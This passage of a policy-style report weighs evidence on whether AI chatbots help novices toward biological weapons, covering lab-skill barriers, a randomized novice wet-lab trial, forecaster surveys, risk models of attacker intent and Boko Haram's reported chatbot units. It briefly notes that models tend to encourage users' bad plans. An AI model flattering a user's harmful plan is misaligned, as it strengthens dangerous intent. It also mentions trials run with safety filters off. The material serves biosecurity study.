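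Whether the novice can learn from a failure also matters. Vibe coders don't need to understand their code, because they can run the app and see whether it works, and a failed attempt takes a few seconds. The comparison with would-be attackers fails when an attempt is slow, expensive or dangerous, or when the result doesn't show what went wrong. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's objection is strongest in these cases, because the attacker needs to know that the advice is good before acting on it.

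She also writes that even error-free instructions do not give people laboratory skills or the expertise to adapt the instructions to local conditions. This objection would still hold if models improved.

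## Carrying it out: hands-on skill, materials and organisation

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley bases her doubts about instructions on the history of bioweapons programmes. She and a colleague interviewed former American and Soviet bioweapons scientists, technicians and managers about what had made their work difficult. She used the interviews in her 2014 book, *Barriers to Bioweapons*, where she argues that the greatest barrier to making these weapons is a lack of specialised knowledge, including knowledge that people can't look up.

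### What written instructions leave out

A protocol is the written recipe for a laboratory procedure. Laboratories usually adapt protocols to their own needs and rarely record the changes, as Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley explains in a passage quoted by Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016) in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*, a set of scholars' comments on her book. Living material makes protocols harder to follow because it reacts to small differences in handling and surroundings. In a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, she mentions biologists who say that their cells look happy but struggle to tell a newcomer what they are seeing. People with this sort of skill often don't know they have it, so a newcomer can't learn it by asking them.

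In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, a post for SecureBio, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) distinguish three things that people call tacit knowledge. "Weak" tacit knowledge is expert judgement that is hard to find, although somebody could write it down or already has. "Somatic" tacit knowledge is muscle memory and other bodily experience. "Communal" tacit knowledge is spread across people who have learned to work together.

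A model trained on millions of documents is well placed to supply the weak kind of tacit knowledge, but not the other two. The Belfer Center at Harvard argues that AI can substitute for tacit knowledge that used to take decades to acquire. That is plausible for expert judgement but much less so for manual skill.

### Five years with teachers, twenty without

In the 1970s the Soviet Union staffed a new weapons laboratory with leading civilian scientists. They needed about five years to learn the work, even though scientists from another weapons facility trained them. The American programme recruited from Harvard, MIT and Cornell but had no experienced weapons scientists to learn from. Its veterans told Ben Ouagrham-Gormley that it took them about two decades to feel they knew enough. By her count, only these two countries succeeded in developing biological weapons, and their success was limited.

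Poor management contributed to the problems of the American and Soviet bioweapons programmes. In *Barriers to bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2014) subtitles her chapter on the American programme "scientific progress, operational failure". As Eden and colleagues summarise the book, the Americans lacked unified management and kept reorganising. Soviet scientists worked under rigid plans and heavy secrecy, concentrated on following the "correct" procedure, and sometimes faked results.

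This is good evidence that money and talent don't quickly produce weapons expertise, but weaker evidence about what a small group could do today. The Americans had to discover things that later workers could learn from others, and a military programme needs more weapons, and more reliable ones, than a terrorist does. The Soviet programme was wasteful, but it produced agents by the ton, so it failed only by a demanding standard.

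The contrast between five years and twenty also suggests that a teacher makes a large difference, although the two programmes differed in many other ways. People who worry about AI could cite this as evidence, but the Soviet trainees' teachers could stand next to them in the laboratory and correct what they were doing.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley asked a former Soviet weapons scientist whether terrorists could make a biological weapon, and he said it would be easy. When she asked him to go through the stages, he thought of something else at each one that they would have to know or obtain, and he decided it wasn't so simple. Former American weapons scientists changed their minds in the same way. This fits her view that experts overlook their own skills. But as Yudkowsky warns, listing many steps can also make an outcome seem less likely than it is.

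### Materials, helpers and time

Materials are a major barrier to nuclear weapons. Making the materials takes expensive and conspicuous technology, so most people couldn't get them even with perfect instruction. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks governments were wrong to apply the same reasoning to biology, where much of the technology has ordinary civilian uses and knowledge is the main barrier. She presents this as reassuring because the knowledge is so hard to acquire. But if AI could convey that knowledge, it would weaken the protection against biological weapons more than the protection against nuclear ones.

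Controls on goods still matter, above all against individuals. A supplier who checks his customers can still refuse to sell someone what a chatbot has told him he needs. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) describes a policy analysis that proposes nine layers of defence. According to the analysts, cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker but mostly can't stop a state, which other countries have to deter instead.

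Someone who lacks a skill can recruit a person who has it, but every recruit might talk. Keeping recruits apart to protect the secret stops them from learning from one another. In the article *Barriers to bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) concludes that secrecy restricts the spread of knowledge and that small programmes, including Aum Shinrikyo's, met the same obstacles as large ones. AI could ease this problem a little by replacing a helper who only gives advice, but it can't replace one who does physical work.

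Long projects also give the police more chances to discover them. Suppose a plot has a 2 per cent chance of discovery each month. It then has about a 30 per cent chance (0.98⁶⁰) of staying secret for five years, and about an 89 per cent chance (0.98⁶) of staying secret for six months. So if AI shortened the project from five years to six months, it would roughly triple the chance of finishing undetected, even if nobody became more skilful. To shorten it that much, AI would have to speed up the physical work as well as the reading.

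### The case that the barrier is overrated

Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a paper for RAND, argue that safety assessments rely too much on tacit knowledge and so give a false sense of security. They examine people who succeeded at difficult technical work, including a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemistry to build a bomb, and past efforts to document how scientists produce viruses. From these cases they list what makes a technical project succeed, and they argue that a language model can put those things into words. They also questioned three models from 2024 about a demanding virology procedure and judged the guidance accurate. They conclude that such models could already guide a motivated user.

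The Norwegian case shows that a determined person can learn hard practical work without joining a weapons programme. But the man did it before chatbots existed, which suggests that some people don't need AI's help. We also can't tell from one success how many others tried and failed. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley could add that chemicals behave more predictably than living organisms. The conversations with the models help us judge how good the advice was, but not whether a beginner could act on it.

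Jia and colleagues make the more modest case that treating laboratory skill as a single barrier makes it look higher than it is. They divide skills by how long they take to learn. Basic manual techniques take days with supervision or weeks without, carrying out a whole protocol in the right order takes weeks to months, and diagnosing a failure that nobody has documented takes years. They note that American universities awarded 131,500 degrees in the biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and that even secondary-school pupils pick up the basic skills quickly. However, most of those people had teachers, which a would-be attacker usually doesn't have.

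### 153 beginners in a laboratory

Active Site's trial is the largest test of whether AI can make up for the lack of a teacher. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The researchers recruited 153 people with no more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the relevant kinds of laboratory work. Most were undergraduates, and half were studying a biological subject, so they had a better start than most people would.

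An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 participants to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety filters switched off. The researchers blocked the first group's access to AI tools, including AI answers in search engines. Everyone had first received four hours of training in using a language model.

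Participants attended 39 four-hour sessions. They worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory on harmless tasks that required standard laboratory skills. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how, and had them choose what they needed from a stock list that included irrelevant items. Participants could try each task as often as they liked. The judges didn't know who had used AI.

The main measure, which the researchers had registered in advance, was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. The table gives the success rates in per cent, with most of the figures for single tasks taken from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

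| Task | Internet plus AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82 | 78 |
| Keeping cells alive (core) | 69 | 55 |
| Second core task | 16 | 18 |
| Third core task | 18 | 12 |
| Follow-up measurement | 10 | 7 |
| All three core tasks | 5.2 | 6.6 |

### Four people against five

Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, recommends asking what any AI evaluation measured and which claims that supports. Here, the rates of 5.2 and 6.6 per cent mean that four people succeeded with AI and five without it. If one more person had succeeded with AI and one fewer without it, the AI group would have had the higher success rate.

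The P value for this comparison was 0.759. If AI made no difference, a result at least this favourable to AI would occur by chance about three times in four. The trial therefore gives no evidence that AI helped people complete the whole sequence, but it doesn't rule that out. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters or raising it to more than two and a half times what it would otherwise be.

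The interval is so wide because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it, and 150 people would have been enough to detect that gap. With the success rate they actually found, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6 to about 12 per cent. It had a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling of the odds, which would have raised the rate to about 17 per cent.

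The researchers combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI raises the chance of success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4-fold, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If the model's assumptions are right, there is an 85 per cent chance that AI helps at all, and a gain of more than 2.6-fold is unlikely. But the researchers chose this analysis after the low completion rates had become clear, so its results are only suggestive. The 1.4-fold estimate is also for a single task. A 1.4-fold gain at each of three independent tasks would multiply to about 2.7-fold, but the researchers' estimate from the same model was only 1.3-fold for the three core tasks together.

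The tasks weren't independent. Multiplying the internet group's three core success rates in the table gives 1.2 per cent, but 6.6 per cent of the group completed all three. For the AI group, the product is 2 per cent, but 5.2 per cent completed all three. The same able or persistent people probably succeeded at several tasks, and the rules allowed people to start one core task only after completing another. Anyone who multiplied the separate rates would have underestimated both groups' success and wrongly predicted that the AI group would do better.

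The AI group also got further through the tasks. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of these, a larger share of the AI group completed the step. The results for steps in the same task are linked, because anyone who reaches the fifth step has also passed the first four, so an early lead carries over into the later counts. Under a model that allowed for this, the probability that AI helped people advance was between 81 and 96 per cent, depending on the task. So AI probably helped people get started and keep going, but few of them reached the end.

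AI helped most clearly with keeping cells alive. The AI group did this about six days sooner on average, and among people who attended nearly every session, 80 per cent succeeded with AI and 63 per cent without. That difference was statistically significant, though it was one of several comparisons. The internet group also did better at this than at any other core task. The researchers had expected it to be hard because beginners traditionally learn it from a mentor, yet more than half the people without AI taught themselves. Jia and colleagues seem to be right on this point.

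Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because video shows how a movement looks better than text can. The comparison is slightly unfair to AI, because its users could divide their votes among several models while YouTube had no close competitor. But between the second and eighth weeks, AI users also came to think that the models had helped them less, while people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them.

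### What the forecasters expected

Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, compares the median predictions with the actual results. Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate forecasts.

| Completing all three core tasks | Internet only | Internet plus AI |
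|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The forecasters expected AI to more than double the success rate, and they overestimated how well beginners would do without it. The virologists, who knew the work best, made the least accurate forecasts. This fits Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's interviews, which suggest that people who have a skill forget how hard it was to learn. But there were only 17 virologists, so the result could be partly chance.

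Parry and colleagues also asked for the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028, whether accidental or deliberate, that would kill at least 100,000 people or do a trillion dollars of damage. After learning the results, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. When they imagined a later trial in which 25 per cent succeeded with AI and 5 per cent without, their median rose to 0.7 per cent. They expected a fivefold gain in laboratory skill to roughly double the risk, presumably because an attack requires more than laboratory skill.

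### Bad hands or bad advice?

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that the trial proves a lack of hands-on skill stops beginners. Researchers from SecureBio and RAND reviewed the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks for one of the core tasks. The task began with planning that could be done entirely at a computer, and according to the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people who reached that stage planned correctly. Only 12 completed the task, so it looked as though the other 44 had failed at the lab work.

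The notebooks, however, showed that 31 of the 60 had used a plan that couldn't work in their last attempt, and that the models had often given wrong advice. Of the 29 people with a workable plan, 12 (41 per cent) succeeded. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better.

If better advice had given all 60 a workable plan and 41 per cent had then succeeded, about 25 people would have completed the task instead of 12. That would be 32 per cent of the AI group, compared with 18 per cent of the internet group. This estimate is probably too high, because the people who planned well may also have been better in the laboratory. Even with a workable plan, 17 of the 29 failed. Both poor advice and a lack of hands-on skill held people back, and newer models directly improve only the advice.

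### Other laboratory evidence

A pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, described in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, was much smaller. Ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a common three-day procedure, five with the internet and five with the internet and ChatGPT o1. On the first attempt, three of the five with AI succeeded, as did one of the five without. If AI made no difference, a gap at least that large in its favour would still arise by chance about one time in four. The paper's totals after a second attempt are four successes with AI and three without, but its description of the second attempts adds up to only two without.

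Experts also helped volunteers who got stuck, which makes both groups' success rates hard to interpret. The researchers say the study was too small for statistical significance, and their observations are more useful than the success rates. An earlier version of the chatbot, which could use pictures and sound, kept telling volunteers to press a red button that their machines did not have. The later model seemed to have overcome this problem, but some people found its answers so long that reading them slowed the work.

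The British government's AI Security Institute has reported more alarming results. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, the institute found that non-experts are almost five times as likely to write feasible laboratory protocols with AI as with the internet alone. Its internal studies also found that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks when they have AI. The first finding is mostly about knowledge and agrees with the desk study by Zhang and colleagues. The second is about physical work, but it doesn't by itself show uplift, since some beginners in the Active Site trial completed hard tasks without AI.

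In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues still described trials with more capable models as future work. After seeing the 2025 results, the forecasters had predicted that only 7 per cent of an AI group would complete the core tasks in a 2026 trial, and 11 per cent in a 2030 trial. They made those predictions before the analysis of the notebooks, and forecasters have tended to underestimate how fast models improve on written tests.

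### How the trial could mislead

The trial understates what AI can do now because its participants used older models. OpenAI released GPT-5 after six of the trial's eight weeks, so participants did most of their work with models that developers have since replaced several times.

Participants' inexperience with AI probably skewed the result in the same direction, though perhaps not by much. Righetti, who helped run the trial, notes in a post for METR, an organisation that tests AI models, that 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image, though doing so might have helped them work out what was going wrong. A determined attacker could spend months learning to get more from a model. But participants who used the models more, or uploaded more images, were no more likely to keep cells alive, the only task for which the researchers could check this.

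The supplied laboratory makes both groups look more capable than they would be on their own. Participants didn't have to find equipment, pay for it or explain to a supplier why they wanted it. The researchers had also simplified some tasks and didn't ask anyone to combine them into a whole project. The effect on the measured uplift is less clear. The trial missed any help AI gives with acquisition and set-up, but if AI doesn't help with those steps, many people who gained from it in the trial would never reach the stage where they could use it in real life.

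The study lasted only eight weeks, and the researchers forbade participants to study at home. With more time, both groups would probably succeed more often. The AI group might turn its early lead into more completed tasks, or the internet group might catch up, as it partly did on the second attempt at Los Alamos. The models' age could make the study understate how much AI helps, but their switched-off safety filters could make it overstate this, because without filters the models were more helpful than the same companies' public versions might be to someone with bad intentions.

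### Does AI bring in new actors?

The Los Alamos researchers define "real uplift" as raising an untrained person's practical skills until they can competently do a complex technical task. This is close to the new-actor test, applied to one part of an attack. By this definition, the Active Site trial found no sign that 2025 models made more people capable of such tasks. About one beginner in fifteen could complete the core tasks without AI, and the share with AI was no higher.

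But the trial was too small to rule out AI enabling a few more beginners to complete the core tasks. By a rough calculation, its results are compatible with up to about six more in every hundred, or up to about 60,000 among a million students. Nearly all of them would be harmless, and completing these tasks is still far from carrying out an attack, but an increase of that size would matter across a whole population.

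In the chain model, the trial set the chance of obtaining a laboratory at 1 and left out secrecy and organisation. A real attacker has to succeed at all three. Even a large gain in laboratory skill doesn't make someone a new actor if he has no realistic way of getting the materials. The gain could count in full for someone who already has a laboratory and some training, but the trial included no such people.

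The trial also covered only the case in which the person with the plan does the work himself. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026) compares its results with those of Zhang and colleagues and concludes that the barriers to knowledge are falling faster than the physical ones. If trained staff or automated equipment carried out a plan that a beginner had made with AI, his lack of hands-on skill would matter much less. He would then depend on other people not to ask what the work was for, and no published trial has tested how often they would ask.

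## Intent: who would want to, and whether easier means change that

Even with good advice, a laboratory and willing helpers, a person would carry out a mass-casualty attack only if they wanted to kill thousands of strangers, and very few people do. The United States has between 5 and 8 homicides a year for every 100,000 people, and Righetti points out that wanting to kill hundreds of thousands indiscriminately is far rarer. How much danger AI adds therefore depends on how many of the people it helps already want to kill on that scale, and on whether easier means would lead others to want to.

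### Why most terrorists hold back

In the mid-1970s Brian Jenkins, a terrorism analyst at RAND, wrote with nuclear weapons in mind that terrorists "want a lot of people watching, not a lot of people dead". Jenkins (1976) argued in *Terrorism and the Nuclear Safeguards Issue* that mass casualties don't serve terrorists' goals and could turn the population against them, so hoaxes and minor incidents are more likely. According to the Los Angeles Times (1985), he said much the same that year about chemical and biological weapons, arguing that killing on that scale would not advance a political agenda.

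This still describes most groups with a political programme, and an epidemic could also kill their own supporters. Righetti reports that both al-Qaeda and the Islamic State steered their scientists towards weapons that don't spread from person to person.

Fear of retaliation restrains states and groups that hold territory. Byman and Subrahmanian say that states that sponsor terrorists generally prefer limited attacks they can deny, and may hesitate to hand over advanced AI because they can't predict what a group would do with it. In *Will Terrorists Go Nuclear?*, Jenkins (2008) wanted American leaders to use such fears by warning that a nuclear attack would endanger the terrorists' own supporters and that any state that armed them would be held responsible. Such threats do little to deter a lone attacker who expects to die.

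By then Jenkins had changed his mind about the dictum. In 2006, as the Manhattan Institute recounts, he wrote that many terrorists, though not all, want "a lot of people watching and a lot of people dead". He thought nuclear terrorism was more likely than it had been in 1975, though not inevitable. Terrorists who want to kill thousands don't necessarily want to kill millions, so his original reasoning may still hold for the largest attacks. But the aims of terrorist groups had shifted within one analyst's career, which is a reason not to assume that aims that are rare now will stay rare.

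### Cults and people who hate society

Someone with no political programme or supporters has none of these reasons for restraint. Aum Shinrikyo's leader wanted to hasten the end of the world, so the risk of alienating the public did not deter him. Righetti, drawing on earlier research, lists three kinds of belief that could lead someone to welcome an epidemic: that the world must end in order to be saved, that humanity is evil or better off not existing, and that the planet needs far fewer people. Very few people who hold some version of these beliefs harm anyone.

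The FBI now classes part of this group as "nihilistic violent extremists", whose crimes stem "primarily from a hatred of society at large" and a wish to see it collapse. The extremism researcher Jacob Ware told Lawfare that the term first appeared in court documents in March 2025, in the case of a man who had killed his parents and meant to kill President Trump. Other violent extremists often want to change a particular policy, but Zacharias Pieri, a professor at the University of South Florida, told PolitiFact that nihilistic ones don't necessarily have a clear objective.

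It is hard to say how many nihilistic violent extremists want mass death. In September 2025 the FBI's director told the Senate that the bureau had 1,700 domestic terrorism investigations open and that "a large chunk" concerned nihilistic violent extremism (Phillips 2025, *FBI’s Patel confirms 1,700 domestic terrorism cases being investigated*). But much of this casework involves 764, an online network whose members blackmail teenagers and share child abuse material, according to The Daily Wire, a conservative news site. These crimes are terrible, but they are weak evidence of who would try to kill thousands.

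Some critics think the label draws attention away from white supremacists. Just Security calls this criticism overstated and cites a preliminary review that found more than two dozen earlier arrests fitting the definition. Byman and Subrahmanian say that many nihilistic extremists seek mass casualties, though they give no count. The category is good evidence that such people exist, but it gives little indication of their number.

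### The headcount argument

Even if such people are extremely rare, their rarity protects the public only while few people have the means. Suppose that 1,000 people in the world are able to carry out some very large attack, and that one person in ten million is willing to. If willingness is as common among the able as among everyone else, the expected number of people who are both is

1,000 × 1/10,000,000 = 0.0001

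If AI makes ten million people able to carry out a mass-casualty attack, the expected number who also want to is 1. The table also gives the chance that at least one such person exists. All the figures are invented.

| People able | Expected number both able and willing | Chance that there is at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0001 | 0.01% |
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 10% |
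| 10,000,000 | 1 | 63% |

Only one factor has grown in this example, and nobody has become more murderous. Yet a world that almost certainly contained no such person now probably contains one. Adler would call this a superficial difference in kind, because a difference of degree explains it.

The expected number rises in proportion to the number of able people, so the argument doesn't by itself pass the jump test. It would pass if a small improvement in a model made a great many people able at once. The argument bears more clearly on the new-defences test, because a government can vet 1,000 specialists, whose employers and colleagues also know them, but can't vet ten million people.

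Airline pilots are perhaps the closest real comparison, since nearly all of them have the means to kill a planeload of people. Righetti cites six attempts at murder-suicide by commercial pilots between 1970 and 2024. With about 333,000 pilots, that is roughly one attempt a year for every three million pilots. Even at that low rate, and despite medical checks, there was an attempt about every nine years. The true rate is probably somewhat higher, because he used a recent count of pilots for the whole period. But someone planning an epidemic would have to stay resolved for months, not just for one flight.

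### Whether the able and the willing are different people

Multiplying the number of able people by the share who are willing assumes that ability and willingness are independent. If the steadiness needed to finish a long training also makes people less likely to want a massacre, existing specialists are safer than average and wider access matters more. Suppose one in 100 million specialists is willing, compared with one in a million of the people AI makes able. If the number of able people then grows from 1,000 to ten million, the expected number who are also willing rises from 0.00001 to about 10. That is a millionfold increase, compared with ten-thousandfold if willingness were the same in both groups. Amodei's worry about malicious but otherwise average people depends on something like this difference in willingness.

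The same lack of steadiness could also cause willing attackers to fail. Someone who hates everybody may be bad at keeping to a plan, and a chatbot can't follow it for them. If only one willing person in a hundred had enough persistence, the expected number in the first example would fall from 1 back to 0.01.

There are no direct data on how long would-be attackers persist. Righetti estimated this from past terrorist plots and a survey of forecasters, and checked the estimate against studies of diets, New Year's resolutions and gym memberships. He concluded that about half of would-be attackers drop out each time the required effort doubles. Of those who would put in one month, around 32 per cent would last three months, 8 per cent a year and 4 per cent two years. The forecasters expected less persistence, with 5 per cent lasting a year and 1 per cent lasting two.

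If Righetti's curve is about right, AI help that cut a project from a year to three months would mean that four times as many of the people who started it stayed to the end. The increase would come entirely from the project requiring less persistence.

Specialists disagree about whether people with technical training are more or less willing to attempt an attack. Four people who reviewed Righetti's estimates thought that technical graduates are less likely to turn to extremism, partly because they tend to do better financially. Two argued the opposite. Righetti assumed that biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience are ten times as likely to attempt an attack as other science graduates, because they know that the option exists and have a better chance of succeeding. If he is right, AI mostly adds people who are less willing than the existing experts, and a simple headcount overstates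 the danger. But his main example is the government scientist suspected of sending the 2001 anthrax letters, and one suspect is weak evidence for a tenfold difference.

### Whether easier means create intent

This report has so far assumed that the share of people willing to attack is fixed, but difficulty probably deters some of them. Righetti compares someone who expects a year of work and a 1 per cent chance of success with someone who expects three months and 20 per cent. The second person gets about eighty times the chance of success for each month of effort, which probably affects who tries.

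History offers some support. Al-Qaeda's leaders at first doubted the plan for the September 11 attacks because of its scale and complexity, and Aum's leader lost faith in biological weapons after repeated failures. But these leaders already wanted to kill on a large scale, and difficulty affected which method they chose. Easier means could therefore raise the death toll without adding attackers, by drawing some of them away from guns and bombs. There is much less evidence that easier means also produce the wish to kill in people who didn't have it.

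Intent changes over time, but often for reasons unrelated to technology. Jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than fifteen during the 2010s, according to figures Righetti cites, although cars and knives had been available all along. People with no ties to a group carried out half of the attacks. Publicity may matter more than availability, since some studies suggest that news coverage of public shootings inspires copycats. But Covid-19 showed the world what an epidemic can do, and it doesn't seem to have made the Islamic State or al-Qaeda more interested in biological weapons. One of Righetti's reviewers thought the experience would deter people. Isolated individuals might react differently from organised groups, but nobody can say by how much.

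A chatbot could also affect a person's resolve directly. Recruits have often come to extremism through friends, relatives or a charismatic recruiter. Byman and Subrahmanian think a chatbot could play part of that role by validating grievances, settling doubts and encouraging commitment over long periods. They add that most isolated people never become terrorists and that extremist material rarely leads to violence on its own. They offer no measurements of whether chatbots make people more violent.

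Talking to a model could strengthen or weaken a person's intent to attack. Models tend to encourage bad plans, and a man who is repeatedly told that his idea is brilliant may keep going when a friend would have told him to stop. But a model might also talk him out of it, or explain the obstacles so clearly that he gives up. The same model could encourage some people and discourage others, so the average effect might be small even if the effect on a few people is large.

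### Righetti's estimate

Righetti's report for GovAI, a research organisation in Oxford, is the most explicit attempt to put ability and intent into one calculation. It covers lone attackers and groups of up to five people who try to start an epidemic, so it leaves out organisations like Aum. He multiplies six factors:

1. the number of people with a given education and enough money,
2. the share of them who could do the laboratory work,
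3. the share of those who would also get past the practical obstacles and the police,
4. the share who would make a serious attempt in a given year,
5. the chance that a release starts an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people, and
6. the number of deaths if it does.

This is the chain model with the number of people added as its first term. He applies it separately to three groups and estimates their willingness as follows.

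| Group | People worldwide | Attempts per million able people a year | The same, if AI gives strong help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience | 150,000 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Science and engineering graduates | 20 million | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Others | 200 million | 0.01 | 0.02 |

In his scenario with strong AI help, the number of people who could do it rises elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000. The yearly chance of an epidemic rises only sevenfold, because most of the newly able people come from the less willing groups.

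In the last column of the table, Righetti assumed that people without doctorates would become twice as willing once they knew that AI had improved their chances. Recalculating from his rounded figures without that assumption gives a yearly risk of about 0.7 per cent instead of 1.1, so the assumption accounts for nearly half of the added risk. Three reviewers considered raising willingness in this way and decided against it, at least one because it seemed too speculative.

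His figures for willingness also conflict. In an appendix he concludes that about one person in a billion would seriously pursue such an attack in a given year, with a range from one in 50 million to one in 5 billion. The model uses one in 33 million for science graduates, which is thirty times as high and outside that range.

The model is more useful for showing how the factors interact. If only the share of science graduates who could do the laboratory work rose, to 10 per cent, expected deaths would stay below 10,000 a year. If only their willingness rose, to one in a million, expected deaths would stay below 33,000. If both rose, expected deaths would exceed 100,000. Adding up separate estimates for ability and intent would miss most of that increase.

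### The experts' survey and what followed

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a broader survey from 2025. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters with strong records to estimate the chance that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028, and how their estimates would change if AI had various capabilities. Respondents estimated the overall risk directly instead of combining estimates for each step, which avoids the multiple-stage fallacy but makes their reasoning harder to check.

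The median expert put the risk at 0.3 per cent a year, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. If AI enabled half of non-experts to do a demanding piece of virology, the estimate was 1.25 per cent, but only 0.4 per cent if developers also strengthened their safeguards and the law required suppliers to check customers and orders. So the experts thought these measures could remove most of the added risk.

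Most of them didn't expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. Going by their earlier answers, the experts should then have put the risk at around 1.5 per cent. But the forecasters whom Parry and colleagues surveyed later that year still gave a median of 0.3 per cent before seeing the Active Site results. The two panels differed, and the later question was slightly broader, so the two results don't strictly contradict each other. They do suggest that people's answers about what they would believe if AI passed a test are a poor guide to what they believe once it has.

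The later panel also disagreed widely. The middle half of its estimates ran from 0.005 to 1 per cent, a two-hundredfold range. The range narrowed after the trial, but by then the forecasters had seen one another's answers as well as the results, and some may have moved towards the group. When they imagined a trial in which half the beginners succeeded at the core tasks, instead of one in twenty, their median estimate rose from 0.3 to 1.3 per cent. A tenfold rise in the success rate thus raised the estimated risk only about fourfold, partly because both surveys counted laboratory accidents as human-caused, and beginners with chatbots have little to do with those.

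Righetti used the 2025 survey's answers as one of his inputs, so his estimate and the survey are not independent evidence. He gave little weight to its answers about intent. Those answers implied that about one in 100,000 biologists with doctorates would spend at least a month in 2026 trying to make a weapon that could start an epidemic. With 150,000 such biologists, that would be one or two people a year, which is hard to reconcile with how few cases are known.

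Public records may miss many cases, though. They show about eight incidents involving one poison in the United States this century, while some specialists told Righetti that more than ten people a year intend to use it. Police forces don't have to report every plot they stop, and abandoned plots may leave no record. Righetti thinks government agencies with access to private information could narrow the uncertainty further than outside researchers can.

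## What attackers have so far done with AI

In the second half of 2026, an AI company, the head of a security service and a researcher who had interviewed former jihadists all publicly described how violent people use chatbots. They reported plenty of use, most of it for conventional weapons and tactics, but gave hardly any measurements of how much the AI helped.

### Boko Haram's AI units

The most detailed account is *God Has Helped Us, and So Will AI*, published in July 2026 by Antonia Juelich, a terrorism researcher at the Cambridge Programme on AI Science and Policy. It concerns Boko Haram, the jihadist movement that has fought the Nigerian government since 2009. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, Juelich held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members in north-eastern Nigeria. Earlier public evidence came largely from what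 terrorists post online, so it was mostly about propaganda.

Juelich's interviewees said each of the movement's two rival factions had set up a special unit to put questions to chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek, and turn the answers into advice for commanders. The units also managed paid subscriptions, with help from contacts abroad. Ordinary fighters, they said, generally couldn't use the tools and had to pass their questions up the ranks.

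Between 2023 and 2025, foreign operatives visited the camps of the Boko Haram faction aligned with the Islamic State to train selected commanders. About 30 to 50 leaders and fighters attended one session. eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks* reports that a former militant told Juelich the trainers used a projector to show how a chatbot works. By these accounts, Boko Haram's commanders learned first and kept the tool from the lower ranks. Broekaert and Clarke found the reverse order in the Islamic State.

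Before an attack, the units asked AI about captured equipment, faulty weapons and explosives. During it they asked for tactical advice, and afterwards they used AI to review what had gone wrong. One former fighter said the group had once sent 200 men and lost 60, and that AI had helped it learn that 20 were sometimes enough. Another told Juelich, "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy," according to the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026).

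The gains that former Boko Haram members described, such as stronger explosives and better-coordinated small units, look like differences of degree. Juelich did not measure how much AI improved the group's abilities, and she did not claim that it enabled attacks that would otherwise have been impossible. The group used AI only for conventional fighting, although some former members were open to mass-casualty weapons. Boko Haram had killed many thousands of people before ChatGPT existed, so AI did not make it capable of mass killing.

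One of these differences could still matter a good deal over time. HSToday points out that a capability lasts longer when a dedicated unit holds it than when it depends on what one member knows. A group that can ask a model questions might cope somewhat better with losing its experts than the Islamic State did when it lost its skilled engineers at Mosul.

### How far to trust the interviews

Juelich had worked on the group for almost a decade. MCAC's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026) reports her saying that it is hard to get people to talk about this subject and that it takes a lot of trust. The interviewees included mid-level commanders and technical specialists, according to ADF Magazine, and such people were in a good position to know. Juelich spoke to each person about twice on average, which gave her some chance to notice contradictions. Members of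 rival factions, who had little opportunity to agree on a story, also described similar units and training.

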